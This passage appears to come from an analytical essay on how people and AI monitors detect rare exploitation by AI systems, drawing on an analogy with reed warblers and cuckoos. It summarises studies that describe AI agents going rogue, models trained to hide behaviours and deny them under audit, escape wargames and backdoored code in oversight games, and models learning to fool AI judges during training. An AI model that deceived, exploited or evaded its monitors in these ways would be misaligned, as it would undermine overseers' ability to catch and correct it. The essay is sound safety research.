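| Person | Training and knowledge of the subject | Prior beliefs, and whether the employer rewards quick acceptance |

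To act on a problem they notice, overseers need the authority and skill to intervene, and an available intervention that isn't too slow or expensive. Gaube and colleagues treat these as separate conditions, so better detection won't help an overseer who can't act on it.

Accuracy scores can hide a shift in the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the design of AI advice can change how much evidence people require even when their overall performance does not change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a large shift in some AI overseers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's criteria or broke one. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how carefully another AI system had checked them.

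With such accounts, the overseers still caught at least 99 percent of the bad recommendations, but the most susceptible model rejected 96 percent of the good ones, up from 58 percent. The two most advanced models hardly changed. The evidence against each bad recommendation was always in view, so the experiment doesn't show how these overseers would handle a well-hidden error.

### Why people miss what is rare

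People who search for something rare often miss it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the classic experiment, in which people missed 30 percent of targets when targets appeared in 1 percent of images, compared with 7 percent when they appeared in 50 percent. Radiologists and airport security officers also tend to miss rare targets.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

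A well-adapted warbler would move its threshold in this direction, so a higher miss rate isn't necessarily a mistake unless the person lets the rarity of the target outweigh the harm of missing it.

The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people probably learn to expect nothing. Overseers of AI systems seldom get such prompt feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and begin to count more borderline cases as targets. The sixth prediction, that vigilance fades when incidents become rare, is therefore weaker for overseers who never learn whether they were right.

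One remedy is to plant known targets among the real cases, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in a tenth of the real displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the real displays without raising more false alarms.

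The benefit did not carry over to other targets. When students had to look for both T and O, and every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding O. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that planted targets draw people's attention to similar shapes rather than making them search more thoroughly. Planted examples of hidden advertising might therefore help overseers find more hidden advertising, but not kinds of exploitation that nobody has thought to plant. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases were no better than having two people read each scan.

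Feedback can also correct the bias by making targets seem more common. In a field experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), people sorted images of blood cells, a fifth of which were cancerous. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous instead of a fifth. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped, because the researchers could then adjust for people's tendency to guess too low.

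### Making suspicion cheap

Reed warblers should reject suspicious eggs only where cuckoos parasitise more than 19 percent of nests, because rejecting loses 0.4 eggs in an unparasitised nest and gains 1.75 in a parasitised one. If the loss fell to 0.04 eggs, the threshold would be 0.04 / (0.04 + 1.75), or about 2 percent. An overseer of AI systems may be able to reduce the loss from mistaken rejections similarly by ordering a second check before rejecting anything.

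As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that discarding an honest report wastes $40 of work and stopping a manipulative one saves $175. Let q be the chance that a suspicious-looking report is manipulative. Discarding it pays if

175q > 40(1 − q),

which is true when q is above 19 percent. Now suppose that a second check costs $4 and is always right. Ordering it loses $4 if the report is honest and gains $171 if it is manipulative, so it pays when q is above 4/175, or 2.3 percent. The overseer should skip the check and discard the report at once only when q is above 90 percent.

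The warbler's critical rate is a share of all nests, whereas q applies only to reports that already look suspicious. The two can be compared using the first check from the earlier example, which flags 90 percent of manipulative outputs and 5 percent of honest ones. The overseer should discard everything flagged if more than about one in 80 of all outputs is manipulative, but should order second checks if more than about one in 770 is.

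A second check that makes mistakes is worth less:

| Share of manipulative reports the second check catches | Share of honest reports it wrongly rejects | It pays when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 5% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 31% |

In the last row, whatever gets past the first check usually gets past the second too, and the overseer would have to be more suspicious to order the second check than to discard the report outright. So a second check that takes few resources is useful only if it can catch what the first one misses.

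*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer follows this kind of arithmetic. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, examined short financial briefs in which looking up a figure took 3 minutes and letting an error through lost 10 hours. Checking every figure took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when the stated error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5 percent. The reviewer checked more as the stated rate rose, but it did not check optimally. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, who may also be under pressure from a manager waiting for the work.

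Reducing the downsides of suspicion would make people quicker to suspect an AI system, but no better at telling exploitation from honest behavior. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes AI judges that had trouble noticing what was missing from AI-written clinical notes. The experiments varied what the judge checked, how it answered, how many votes it had and how the instructions were worded, and also let a program rewrite the instructions. Each change reduced either missed omissions or false alarms but increased the other, and none made the judge good enough to use.

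Some rules may also encourage too much suspicion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that focusing only on this bias may lead providers to design systems that encourage overseers to overcorrect, which would mean more rejection errors. A second check reduces the damage if it clears honest work before anyone discards it.

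### Sharing warnings

An overseer who sees few cases of exploitation could learn from cases that others report, as reed warblers learn from their neighbours' alarms. In September 2026, OpenAI published reports of six incidents in which its AI agents had misbehaved, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). In October it published four more. OpenAI rated two of these as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

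A report is more useful if readers can tell from it what to look for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used, and give them to investigators on request. But published accounts often contain very little information, according to the catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 of which came from documents that one company, Anthropic, released with its models. Companies anonymously shared only two more incidents.

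Users may also give warnings without meaning to. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog how AI models can infer from users' reactions in conversations that a system has behaved badly, even when the users haven't realised anything is wrong. More capable models do this better. The method could help find exploitation that no single user would report, but it relies on users reacting in some way. In the conspiracy experiment, the reactions of people who gave the misleading model higher ratings might have wrongly suggested that it was behaving well.

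The main difficulty with incident reports is that publishing them may make the company that writes them look bad. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI chose not to disclose the incident, saying it was similar to others it had already shared. The public learned of it from outside researchers.

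Leaving out similar cases may seem harmless, but overseers need to know how often something happens as well as that it can happen. Even a company that publishes everything it finds can give a false impression of the danger. The number of reports is

incidents × share noticed × share published.

If a company notices half of the 100 incidents in a year and publishes half of those it notices, readers see 25. If there are 200 incidents the next year but the company notices only a quarter, and again publishes half of those, readers still see 25. To find out whether the danger is growing, somebody has to separately estimate the share of incidents the company notices, for instance by planting known incidents and counting how many it finds.

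### Second opinions

The second prediction was that a private, independent standard will matter more than keen perception. People could get such a standard by running the same task several times with different systems and comparing the results. Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal could compare the results of four markets but still hardly distinguished the stronger agent from the weaker one, so it may be better to have software compare the results and point out the differences.

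In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This gap is worrying because a biased adviser can exploit people by leaving out the better option. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, which add up when an overseer acts on every system's reports.

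How an overseer combines opinions matters a great deal when targets are rare. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51.1 percent of cancerous cells when only a tenth of the images showed one. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person has a chance s of spotting a target, the chance that at least two out of three spot it is

s³ + 3s²(1 − s),

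which is smaller than s whenever s is below one half. A majority therefore makes things worse when most people miss the target.

The overseer could instead investigate whenever anyone objects. Seven people who each miss 51.1 percent of targets would all miss the same one less than 1 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent. But if each also raised a false alarm in 5 percent of clean cases, at least one of them would object to 30 percent of the clean cases, so this rule needs a second check that takes little effort.

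People can also get a second opinion from a system told to argue for the opposite answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject. When two copies of the same advanced model argued for opposite answers, the share of people who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy didn't improve when one model argued for one answer and people could question it.

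The improvement is useful but modest, since a coin toss would get 50 percent right. Weighting votes by confidence did better, raising groups' accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, which could be due to chance. In panels of identical AI models, outnumbered judges abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Agreement among identical overseers is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

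### Audits for hidden behaviour

An audit examines the AI system itself instead of one output at a time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well audits work on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one and made ten guesses about what was wrong.

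Using only ordinary conversation, investigators made at least one correct guess in 35.5 percent of investigations. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied prompts and collect the responses, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that look inside the model helped with some targets but did worse overall than the best tools that only used its responses. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence but the investigator failed to use it, as when a warbler pecks at a foreign egg but leaves it in the nest.

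The test was lenient in one respect, because an investigator with ten guesses could make nine false accusations and still succeed. Every model tested also had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often an audit would wrongly flag a model without one. The investigator was a small model, though, and a more capable one might do better. The success rate also depended greatly on how the researchers had created the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of investigations of models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, but the tools helped much less with models that had learned from examples. Stronger training against confessing made the audits harder still.

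### When the overseer is the weaker system

If people can't follow an AI system's work, a weaker but more trusted AI model could oversee it for them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the success of such oversight depends on the gap between the two. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the stronger side's rating in a particular game is D points higher, the weaker side wins with probability

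1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

so a lead of 400 leaves it one chance in 11. A model's rating for general ability may not match its skill as an overseer, so the researchers measured how skill in each of four games rises with general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the stronger model led by 400 points in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | Side that gains more from greater general ability |
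|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% | Overseen model |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Overseer |

The rate for debate is much the highest, but a judge in a debate would be right half the time by guessing. All the rates fall further as the gap grows, though the rate for debate levels off at about 50 percent.

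These estimates assume that the overseer can close the gap in stages when that improves its chances. A trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 80 percent of the time all succeed only 51 percent of the time. More stages help in games that favour the overseer, but a single stage is best where the overseen model has a large advantage. The estimates aren't forecasts, because the games are much simpler than real oversight and the models misbehaved because the researchers told them to.

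An overseer's weakness can matter less when its task is narrower. In *FormalJudge* (2026), an AI model only extracts facts from a record of what an agent did, and a logic program checks whether those facts break a rule. This method identified deception with more than 90 percent accuracy even when the judge had about a tenth as many parameters as the agent, while ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents grew. The method should work best for rules that people can write down exactly, such as a ban on reporting a test that never ran. Writing an exact rule for whether advice serves the person who asked for it would be much harder.

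### Training against the detector

Training can teach a system to satisfy any of these independent standards without behaving any better, just as it can with the human evaluators in the RLHF experiment. Wang (2026) demonstrated this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training two small models on school mathematics problems. The reward was the approval of an AI judge that couldn't see the correct answers.

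| Judge, for the smaller of the two models | Answers the judge accepts, before and after training | Correct answers, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The largest of these judges accepted an answer in which the larger trained model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. When Wang rewarded that model for correct answers instead of the judge's approval, its accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, so rewarding approval was at least partly responsible for the lack of progress.

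Better judges were fooled less deeply. Work by Engels and colleagues suggests that the gap in ability between model and judge matters too, but this is less clear. In the two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, models that were further behind their judge fooled it sooner, when a simple effect of the gap would have made them slower. But there were only 12 combinations of model and judge, and nearly all the judges were larger than the models they judged. The experiment does show that a judge can be exploited without being the weaker party.

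Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to measure the result. This doesn't remove the pressure entirely, because a developer who discards every model that fails these checks and tries again until one passes is still selecting models that pass. The checks stay informative for longer if developers use them rarely and look for the cause of a failure before they retrain.

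### Limits that need no detection

Some defences work even if nobody recognises the exploitation. Reed warblers can abandon a brood that stays in the nest too long, even if they don't know it is a cuckoo. Similarly, an overseer can limit how much an AI agent spends, how long it runs or how many steps it takes before a person has to approve more.

Such limits are already common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, which found that 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The limits may be intended more to prevent ordinary errors than exploitation, but they restrict both.

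A cap works best where exploitation takes more of some resource than honest work does. The warblers' time limit works because a cuckoo chick needs longer in the nest than their own chicks do. If an agent's honest purchases never exceed $30, a limit of $50 per task would prevent a large theft without blocking any honest purchase. A dishonest agent could still steal $20 per task, which would come to $5,000 over 250 tasks, so the overseer also needs a limit on the total.

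A spending cap does little about exploitation that looks like normal use. A provider that overstates its token counts by a few percent could stay within any budget large enough for honest work, and a biased recommendation costs no more to produce than a fair one. Caps can also block useful work, since an agent that has to stop after ten steps can't finish a long task. A user who raises the limit whenever the agent asks again has to judge whether its work is honest.

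Those requests can take up much of a person's time, and an agent's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.
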